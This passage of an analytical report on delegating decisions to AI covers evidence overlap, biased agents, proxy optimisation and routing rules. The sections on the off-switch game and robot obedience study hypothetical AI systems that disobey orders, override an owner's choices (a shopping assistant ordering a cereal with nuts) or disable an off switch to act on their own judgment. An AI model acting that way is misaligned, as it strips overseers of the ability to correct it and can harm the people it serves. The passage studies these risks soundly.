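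The simplest check is to count how often the person and the system are both wrong. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person was wrong on 30 and the system on 10. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 3 questions, but they were both wrong on 5. That suggests they share some evidence, although 5 cases are too few to be sure. Their errors may also coincide because some questions are hard for everyone, even when the person and the system use different evidence.

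In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), who also built the original model, give a method for estimating the overlap when both the person and the system state probabilities. An analyst converts the probabilities to log-odds and separates the cases where the true answer was yes from those where it was no. For each group, the analyst fits a line that predicts the person's log-odds from the system's. The average of the two slopes estimates the overlap. The cases need to be separated because two good judges will often agree simply by both being right.

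Kong and colleagues applied a version of this method to an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two language models from 2024. They got 61% right alone and 82% with help. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for the stronger model, GPT-4o, and 0.13 for the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b. By subject, the estimate was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning.

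These numbers are rough. A second method, which inferred overlap from how people used the advice, gave higher figures and reversed their order, with 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. The data contained little detail about any one person's confidence, so the first method relied on the share of people who got each question right. It may therefore partly measure whether people and the AI found the same questions hard. An estimate close to one half is too uncertain for an organisation to rely on when deciding whether advice will help or harm.

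An analyst can measure the human's contribution directly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much one party's decisions could improve the best result achievable by someone who already has the other party's decisions. To apply this idea, the analyst can fit one statistical model that predicts the right answer from the system's output, and another that also uses people's unaided answers. If the second model predicts no better on new cases, people's answers probably add little.

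A poor result in this test can also mean that the data left out something people use. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, using only the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for people, and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. People had read Llama's actual answers and could apparently spot some of the bad ones.

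An organisation can find out which evidence makes the difference by withholding one kind at a time, as the radiology experiment did with clinical history. If people's accuracy falls without evidence that the system doesn't use, that evidence is part of what the human contributes. The organisation could then give it to the system too, or make sure people have time to look at it.

### What to do when the overlap is high

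Persuading people to trust a system more can correct underweighting, but it can also make their decisions worse when they and the system share much of the same evidence. In Kong and colleagues' model of yes-or-no questions, a person who ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence full weight can become less accurate than she was alone once more than half of that evidence is shared. The people in their data gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of full weight, and at that weight the model predicts harm only if more than about 86% of the evidence is shared. Training that raises trust without teaching people to allow for shared evidence removes some of the protection that this low weight gives them.

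A better remedy may be to change what the system contributes. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that developers could train systems to focus on information people are not already using. As noted earlier, a less accurate system with new evidence can help even a perfect user more than a more accurate one without it. *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, from Wharton Human AI Research, reports Moehring's point that such a system also removes the risk of double-counting.

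The appraiser's case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose she replaces her software with a program that has only 6 facts, all of them new to her. Its precision is 3, and its loss alone is 0.0435, which is worse than hers. But because its facts don't overlap with hers, her simple way of combining the estimates is now correct, and her loss falls to 1/27, or 0.0370, which is better than any result in the earlier table.

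A system is even more useful if it tends to err in the opposite direction from the person. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that a decision-maker can then guarantee an average improvement, even without knowing exactly how good the person's and the system's information is.

### Where the model's assumptions may fail

Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a fixed property of a field of work. They argue that a better system draws more facts from the same pool. Suppose the pool holds 100 facts and an expert knows 70 of them. If a system goes from 10 facts to 20, the number it shares with the expert will probably rise from about 7 to about 14, so the overlap stays near 0.7.

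This fails if the new system draws on a different pool of information. Appraisal software may start using photographs of the interior, which raises the overlap because the appraiser already saw the interior on her visit, or satellite images that she never sees, which lowers it. The difference between GPT-4o and Llama on the same questions suggests that overlap depends on the system as well as the field. An organisation should estimate the overlap again after a major upgrade.

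People can change the overlap too. A radiologist who knows that the AI checks for one condition may spend more time on others, which lowers the overlap and makes the pair stronger. She may also look less carefully, which lowers the overlap but weakens her own evidence. A fall in overlap is a good sign only if the person's unaided accuracy does not drop.

In the model, people also never learn how their evidence relates to the system's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. These figures alone can't show whether they had learned when the AI was right or had stopped questioning it.

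Correlation neglect is only one way to misuse advice. In the model, people judge the quality of their own evidence correctly and use it perfectly when they work alone. But Moehring told Krass about an experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they overestimated their own information. Teaching them about shared evidence would not have fixed that, so an organisation needs to find out which mistake its people make before it chooses a remedy.

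## Checking whether the system pursues the delegator's goals

Many systems pursue a goal slightly different from the delegator's, a possibility this report has so far set aside. A supplier's ordering software may favour large orders, and a video service may rank clips by how long people watch rather than by how glad they are afterwards. Greater accuracy does not close this preference gap, and may make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome.

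Economists study this difficulty as a principal-agent problem. The principal is the person or organisation that wants something done, and the agent is whoever does it. The agent usually knows more, which is why the principal delegates, but may have different goals.

### A better-informed agent with a different target

Suppose the manager of a bakery chain decides each week how many tonnes of flour to buy. Her loss is the square of her error, as it was for the house appraiser. Her own estimate has an error variance of 4, so her average loss is 4 when she decides alone.

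The mill offers software that works out her needs exactly but orders *b* tonnes more, because the mill earns more from larger orders. If she lets it place the orders, she loses *b*² every week. This equals her loss from guessing when *b* is 2, so she should delegate if *b* is 1, when she loses only 1. If *b* is 3, she loses 9, more than twice her loss from guessing.

If the software also makes random errors with variance *v*, the expected loss from delegating is *v* + *b*², where *b* is the gap. If *v* is 2 and the gap is 1.5 tonnes, the loss is 4.25, slightly more than from deciding alone. An upgrade that removed the random errors would cut it to 2.25. But if the gap is 3 tonnes, no upgrade to the software's knowledge can bring the loss below 9.

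A manager who knows the gap is 1 tonne could ask for a recommendation and subtract 1 tonne. This works well if the software follows a fixed formula, but a mill that expects her to subtract 1 tonne can add 2 instead.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an adviser reveals when its goals differ from those of the person it advises. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the manager knows only that she needs between 10 and 16.9 tonnes, with every amount equally likely, so that guessing the middle of the range gives an error variance of 4. If the software wants her to buy 1 tonne more than she needs, the most informative advice she can get is "low", which covers 10 to 11.5 tonnes, or "high", which covers the rest. She then buys the middle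 amount of the reported range, 10.7 or 14.2 tonnes.

The boundary is at 11.5 because at that point the mill would like to sell her 12.5, which is equally far from both amounts. If the software gave more precise reports, the mill would gain by exaggerating, and the manager would stop believing them. Once the gap exceeds about 1.7 tonnes, even reports of "low" and "high" are no longer credible.

### Delegating, asking for advice and setting limits

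The table gives the manager's average loss under four arrangements. In the last one, the software places the orders but can't exceed a cap, which she sets at the best level for each gap.

| Gap (*b*) | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate | Delegate with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.11 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 3.80 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better by delegating a decision than by keeping it and asking the agent for advice, as long as the conflict between their goals is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent with the final say has no reason to distort what it knows, so the principal's only loss comes from the difference in their goals. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than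 delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

According to *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), the result requires that both sides know the size of the gap, that the agent is fully informed, and that the principal has no private information. If any of these conditions fails, advice can be better than delegation. The last one fails whenever the person has evidence that the system lacks, as the radiologists did with clinical histories. The argument also depends on the adviser shaping its advice to influence the decision, which a simple formula does not do.

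A cap helps because the principal can use the agent's knowledge while ruling out the decisions that would hurt her most. The economist Bengt Holmström developed this idea in 1984. With a gap of 3 tonnes, a cap of 13.9 makes delegation slightly better than deciding alone, whereas unlimited delegation is much worse. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best set of permitted decisions for a range of cases and shows that a single interval is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. The manager needs to know whether the software tends to order too much or too little, since a minimum order would not restrain a mill that wants to sell more.

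Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested these ideas in a laboratory experiment in which a manager and a worker had to choose among three projects. Only the worker could see which of four situations they were in. In three of these, the same project was best for both, and in the fourth their interests were opposed. Managers who delegated let workers choose from fewer projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers did not clearly switch between delegating and asking for advice as the chance of conflict changed. Advice was also more informative than the simplest version of the theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when interests clashed.

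### Keeping the right to overrule

A principal who keeps the final say may not control the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal who knows little about the options will sensibly approve whatever the agent proposes, because her own choice would probably be worse. The agent then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

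In their model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the agent learns enough to make a proposal with probability *e*. The principal's best project is worth *B*, and the agent's favourite is worth a share *α* of that to her on average. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Suppose *B* is 100, *α* is 0.6, the agent is always informed and the principal is informed 10% of the time. Her expected result is 10 + 54 = 64, and the agent in effect makes nine decisions out of ten. If she studies the options harder and is informed half the time, her expected result rises to 80. But an agent who expects her to overrule him may put in less effort. If he then learns enough in only half the cases, her expected result falls to 65, and a gain of 1 over the original 64 may not justify her extra work.

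This loss of initiative is a reason to give human specialists formal authority, but a weaker reason to give it to software, which usually analyzes a case just as thoroughly whether or not someone may overrule it. The warning about approval without knowledge applies to both specialists and software.

### How a proxy goal makes optimisation harmful

The mill has an obvious motive to bias its software, but a preference gap can also arise when nobody wants one. Designers can rarely specify everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete proxy eventually does harm.

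Their example is a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four amounts. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure than well-being.

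The table shows one possible path. Revenue and engagement both start at 2, diversity and well-being at about 6.8, and none can fall below zero. The system raises revenue and engagement equally by lowering diversity and well-being.

| Proxy (revenue + engagement) | Diversity + well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 12.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
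| 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

A weak optimiser that got stuck at a proxy score of 10 would produce the best possible outcome, while a stronger one that reached the maximum score, 41% higher, would leave the designers worse off than when they started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be unlimited. For any level of value, however low, full optimisation of the proxy leads to that level or below it, under these assumptions:

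- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so the system eventually can't raise one attribute without lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute, rewards increases in the ones it includes, and never changes.
- The system pushes the proxy as high as it can go, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

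The proof starts with the set of all achievable states that are at least as good as any chosen level of value. The third assumption guarantees that one of these states has the highest proxy score in the set. From there, the system can lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards. This increases the proxy score, so the state with the highest score overall must be outside the set and therefore worse than the chosen level.

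Delegators should check whether these assumptions fit their case. A diagnostic program that only reports a probability has little power to move resources from one goal to another. Some outcomes left out of the score improve along with the measured ones, at least for a while. The theorem describes the end result of optimisation, so it doesn't show when a particular system will start to do harm. It applies best to systems that act on the world continually and powerfully in pursuit of a fixed score.

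One remedy is to make the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but engineers would have to protect many things that nobody has written down. Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy. In the example, raising revenue and engagement was right at first, because they were scarce, but wrong after the total peaked at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps updating the proxy to cover what currently matters most can steadily improve outcomes, if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The system must also let the person change its goal.

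### Should the system obey?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have reason to let a person correct it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

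Suppose the action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits for her decision and she always chooses correctly, the expected value is 7, because she blocks the action when it would be harmful. This is Good's result about free information with the roles reversed, since the robot now benefits from a second opinion.

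If the person chooses wrongly in a share *m* of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 10*m*, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than 30% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is almost certain what it should do and the toddler barely knows when to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error.

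A designer could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would be less useful. The incentive to wait also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot that could find out another way might estimate that it would do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. One kind of robot follows every order, so it can do no better than the person's judgment. Another infers from past orders what the person wants and acts on that, even if it means disobeying the latest order. They prove that the ideal robot of the second kind does better on average than the obedient one, unless the person never errs, in which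 case the two do equally well.

The proof assumes that the robot's model can represent everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of these things out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm, and the robot still did better than the one that always obeyed.

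Features missing from a system's model of the delegator's goals are harmful because the system can treat good choices as mistakes. For example, a shopping assistant might model its owner's preferences about price and taste but not allergies. If the owner keeps refusing a cheap, well-reviewed cereal because it contains nuts, the model can explain the refusals only as mistakes, so the assistant orders the cereal anyway. More data about prices and tastes would make the assistant more confident in this error.

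In the flour example, whether the system should obey the manager or act on its own model depends on her skill and on how likely the model is to leave out something important. Suppose her orders have an error variance of 4, so obeying her gives an average squared error of 4. A system that acts on its own model makes no error if the model is complete, but misses by 6 tonnes, a squared error of 36, if the model has an important omission. Acting on the model is better only if the chance of such an omission is below 4/36, or about 11%. If the manager were more skilled and her error variance were 1, the chance would have to be below 1/36, or about 3%.

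Obedience therefore protects against the system's errors with little loss when people are competent and the system's model is doubtful, but it makes outcomes much worse when people err often and the model is well tested. The current dispute over handing decisions to AI is partly about which of these situations describes advanced systems. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

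They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it also works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence of what the person wants. A robot with a complete model should nearly always agree with the order, because almost any order makes sense under some set of preferences. If the robot often disagrees, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

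### What a delegator can check

An organisation can run a similar test by having the system make recommendations for a few weeks while a person still makes the decisions. Each time the two disagree, staff check whether the person's choice could make sense given the goals the system takes into account. If several choices make sense only for some other reason, such as an allergy, they suggest that the system is missing a goal rather than that staff were careless.

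Delegators should also find out what the developers trained the system to maximise, list the outcomes they care about that this objective leaves out, and measure those separately. A single trial before launch is not enough. An audit of the content service when its proxy score reached 10 would have found everything going well, including the total value. By the time the score reached 14, the total value had fallen below its starting point, though the proxy score was still rising.

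Average accuracy can hide a gap between the system's goals and the delegator's, even when she measures accuracy by her own standard. Software that always orders 1 tonne too much has an average squared error of 1, and so does software whose errors average zero with a variance of 1. The second program's errors largely cancel out over time, but the first makes the bakery buy 52 unneeded tonnes a year. The manager can tell them apart by averaging the errors with their signs kept. If individual errors are typically about 2 tonnes, the average over 100 past orders is accurate to about 0.2 tonnes, so a bias of 1 tonne would be obvious.

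A bias that appears only in certain cases is harder to find. Suppose the payoffs are those in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment, the manager's and worker's interests clash in 3% of cases, and the manager delegates everything. She gets about 96% of the best possible average payoff, but in the cases of conflict she gets 10 when she could have had 120. A random check of 20 decisions could easily miss these cases, and the worker's good record elsewhere would be weak evidence about them.

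The delegator therefore has to find cases where the system, or whoever built it, would gain from a different answer than the delegator would. The bakery manager could compare the software's orders in weeks when the mill has surplus flour to sell with those in otherwise similar weeks when the mill has none.

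## Deciding who has the final say

When a system and a person give different answers, an organisation needs a rule for which answer to act on. It can let the system decide, let the person decide with the system's advice, route each case to one of them, or combine their answers with a formula.

Letting the system decide is fast and cheap, and it preserves the system's full accuracy. It suits decisions where people have little evidence to add and the system pursues the right goal. But either condition could stop holding without anyone noticing.

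A person who makes the final decision with a system's advice can use facts missing from its data, and it is clear who is responsible for the outcome. But the outcome depends on how well she weighs the advice, and people weighed it badly in many of the experiments described earlier.

Under a routing rule, the person has more time for the cases she receives, and she can't double-count the system's evidence because she never combines it with her own. But the organisation has to know in advance who does better on which cases, and it gives up whatever the other party would have contributed to each one.

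A formula can weigh the person's answer and the system's consistently. In the X-ray experiment, a statistical combination of the two would have beaten most of the radiologists, even though seeing the AI's probabilities did not help them on average. Setting the weights requires past cases that include both answers and the correct one. People may also change what they report once their judgment is only an input to the formula. A loan officer who knows that her opinion makes up a fifth of the score can exaggerate it to get the result she wants.

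### Formulas against human judgment

The case against letting people freely overrule a system long predates modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with statistical ones, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better (recounted in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015, *Algorithm Aversion*). Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while human judges did better in far fewer.

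These studies mostly compared people with formulas, so they are evidence against letting people decide alone. They are weaker evidence against letting a person see the formula's answer and overrule it, because she might accept it nearly every time and step in only when she knows something the formula leaves out. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge a "broken leg". A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula's prediction.

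In practice, people seem to find too many exceptions to a formula. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites five studies from 1981 to 1999 as evidence that people's adjustments often make a formula's forecasts worse. Expertise does not necessarily help. In a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse.

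### When people reject an algorithm and when they accept it

People overrule good formulas partly because they have seen them fail. In the first of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first went through 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate the model was, how accurate they were, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

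Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In all five of their studies, the forecasting model outperformed people. Yet participants who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to contradict this. In six experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

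Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a woman's own estimate is 100 and an adviser's is 200. She moves to 130 if she thinks the adviser is a person and to 140 if she thinks it is an algorithm, so she prefers the algorithm. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than she is, the best answer might be 180, and she is still giving the algorithm's advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues note that people underweight advice in general.

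The two sets of experiments also differed in what people had seen and how much control they had. Someone who has never seen an algorithm fail can go by its reputation, but many of Dietvorst's participants had just watched one make mistakes. They also had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, and could not step in if one looked wrong. An organisation should therefore not assume that people's initial trust in a new system will survive its first visible errors.

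The direction of the error can also matter. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes the grading experiment mentioned at the beginning. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answer elements were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four elements were correct and the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

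When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points further away, a 22% larger gap. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the average gap was about 1.9 points for teachers who thought it came from a colleague and 1.8 for those who thought it came from an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

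Teachers deferred to the AI's harsh grade but not its lenient one, so general trust in AI doesn't explain their deference. On average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when the AI was harsh.

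The label made less difference than the proposed grade. These teachers could work out the fair grade from the list in front of them, but many still left much of a colleague's error uncorrected. An organisation that gives people the final say can't count on them to correct even obvious mistakes, whoever made them.

### Giving people a limited say

People who would reject a system outright may accept it if they can change its answers a little. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2018 paper, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged or only their own, and 32% chose the model.

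In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. Both groups made more accurate forecasts than the first, mainly because more people in them used the model. People in the second group who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average.

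In a later study in the same paper, people's willingness to use the model did not depend on how much they could change it. In another, limited adjustments led to better results over time than unlimited ones, and people who could adjust the model did not lose confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes. An organisation may therefore need to give up very little of a system's accuracy to get people to use it.

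But the model used the same nine facts about each student that the participants saw, so the participants' adjustments could not add new evidence. A nurse or a loan officer often knows something the system doesn't, and a tight limit on adjustments would keep them from making full use of it. If the system has missed a broken leg, the right correction is large, and a cap of 10 percentiles rules it out. Where such exceptions are rare but serious, limiting how often people overrule the system makes more sense than limiting the size of their corrections. A hospital could hardly refuse a justified override because a doctor had used up her quota, but it could ask for a second opinion once she passed a certain number.

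### Tests with language models

Recent experiments with language models have compared several of these arrangements. *AI, Take the Wheel* tested formal delegation and advice in 24 trivia matches, in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. Before some questions, a team could choose to let an AI answer on its own or mute it. On others, the players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then made the final decision.

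The players were fairly good at deciding when to delegate. According to *AI, Take the Wheel*, eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. Those eight achieved 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew every answer in advance. But 73% of muting decisions came after the best moment, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

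With advice, the teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one AI repeated their own wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time, perhaps because they treated the agreement as independent confirmation. The organisers had chosen questions on which people and AIs have different strengths, so these results probably show collaboration at its best.

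Results were less favourable when the task was checking research. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT do the work with minimal oversight. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led teams but no better than the teams without AI.

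When ChatGPT led the work, the reproduction rate was 37%. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this could still be useful for papers that nobody has the time or money to check. Delegating to a system that is worse than the available experts can be worthwhile if the alternative is no review. The ranking applies only to the versions of ChatGPT the teams used, and a stronger model could reverse it.

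An organisation can decide who has the final say case by case, based on how confident the system is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for choosing which cases to automate and which to give to people with the AI's help, without requiring a detailed theory of how people think. In an online fact-checking experiment that tested the method, people's overconfidence again led them to give the AI too little weight, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. Both findings favour automating the cases where the AI is confident, since a person reviewing them is likely to add little effort and may still wrongly overrule the AI.

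### Routing and learning to defer

A routing rule that goes only by the system's confidence takes no account of how well the person does on the cases she receives.

Suppose 80% of a hospital's scans are clear and 20% are blurred. The system is right on 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the blurred ones, while a doctor is right on 85% of the clear scans and 80% of the blurred ones. Alone, the system would be right on 88% of all scans and the doctor on 84%. If the doctor reads the blurred scans and the system reads the clear ones, together they would be right on 92%. But if the doctor were right on only 50% of the blurred scans, the same split would give 86%, and the hospital would do better to let the system read everything.

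Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that assigns each case to either the system or the person, whichever is predicted to be more likely to be right. Developers collect past cases with the system's answer, the person's unaided answer and the correct answer, and use them to train a rule that makes this prediction from a case's features. They can also train the system and the rule together, so that training focuses the system on the cases it will decide.

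The rule needs new data after it goes into use. Once the doctor stops reading clear scans, nobody can tell whether she has become better or worse at them. The hospital can keep track by sending a small random sample of every kind of scan to both the doctor and the system.

### Why confidence alone can't settle a disagreement

Collecting these joint records takes time, but a hospital can't always safely skip it, even if both parties already state calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule for combining those probabilities, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, is safe in every situation.

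The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situations.

Suppose two hospitals have 200 patients each. In both, a doctor and an AI each estimate every patient's chance of being ill as either 80% or 40%.

| Doctor | AI | Patients | Ill in hospital A | Ill in hospital B |
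|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 40% | 40% | 80 | 35 | 25 |

The doctor and the AI are calibrated in both hospitals. For example, the doctor gives 100 patients in hospital A an 80% chance of being ill, and 80 of them (75 + 5) are ill. Deciding alone, either one would call a patient ill at 80% and healthy at 40%, and would be right for 140 of the 200 patients (70%).

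When they disagree, the one who says 80% is more confident, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. A rule that follows the more confident party therefore calls all 40 of these patients ill. This is usually correct in hospital B, where the rule scores 75%, but usually wrong in hospital A, where it scores 65%, which is worse than the doctor or the AI alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% for each of these patients, so it leads to the same decisions and scores.

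The opposite rule, which calls the 40 patients healthy, scores 75% in hospital A and 65% in hospital B. Nobody can choose between the rules by looking at the probabilities, because the same pairs occur equally often in both hospitals. Always following the doctor scores 70% in both.

A case like Hospital A could arise quite naturally. The doctor and the AI might each recognise some harmless shadows that the other mistakes for disease. Both might also give a 40% chance of disease to a large group of scans that neither can read well. Then, when only one gives 40%, the patient is usually healthy, but when both do, the patient is ill almost half the time.

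A more complicated rule could follow the doctor for some pairs of probabilities and the AI for others. Peng and colleagues show that such a rule can also do worse than both the doctor and the AI. They combine one set of cases, on which the rule does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI, with another, on which it does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor.

The main exception is complete certainty. A calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so a rule can safely follow that party whatever the other thinks. One party can therefore normally decide, while the other corrects only the errors it is certain about. A probability of 95% is not enough, because a party that gives 95% may be right that often overall but much less often when the other party disagrees. People who say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital would have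 to check their record before relying on this exception.

The trivia matches had the same problem. When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers worked about as well as guessing.

A decision rule can get around the theorem if it is based on data about how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, which is why learning to defer can work. Hospital A could look up its 40 past disagreements and find that only 10 of those patients were ill. If disagreements were evenly split between ill and healthy patients, only about one in 900 samples of that size would include 10 or fewer ill patients. The hospital could then adopt the rule that classifies patients as healthy when the two parties disagree. It would need more cases if the parties used many different probabilities, because each combination would come up less often.

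Knowing that the evidence is independent also helps. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients are ill, and the doctor's and the AI's errors are unrelated both among ill patients and among healthy ones. If one puts a patient's chance of being ill at 80% and the other puts it at 40%, the combined estimate is 64%, so the hospital should treat the patient as ill. But organisations can rarely assume independence, as the earlier discussion of shared evidence showed.

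The theorem is about guarantees and does not show how often simple rules fail. It also applies only to yes-or-no decisions scored by how many are right. If a hospital needs a probability and scores it by squared error, the average of two forecasts never does worse than the less accurate one.

### When the system changes

People who work with a system for a long time can learn where it goes wrong, which is a good reason to let them decide when to follow it. An update can make that knowledge obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting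 its predictions for them.

They tested this in an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept an AI's answer or ask for the correct one. Accepting the AI's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while asking earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

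Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received a more accurate AI, which was right 85% of the time. Their results improved if the new AI made only errors that the old one had also made. If it made errors on new kinds of object, their results fell below those of workers who had kept the old AI, because they had to learn the new AI's weaknesses.

Such an update can cost a worker most of her earnings. A worker who knew exactly when to trust the old AI would earn $3.20 from 100 objects by accepting its 80 correct answers. Suppose the new version makes only 15 errors, but all of them fall among the 80 objects on which she has learned to trust the AI. If she doesn't notice, she earns $2.60 on 65 of those objects and loses $2.40 on the other 15, which leaves her with 20 cents.

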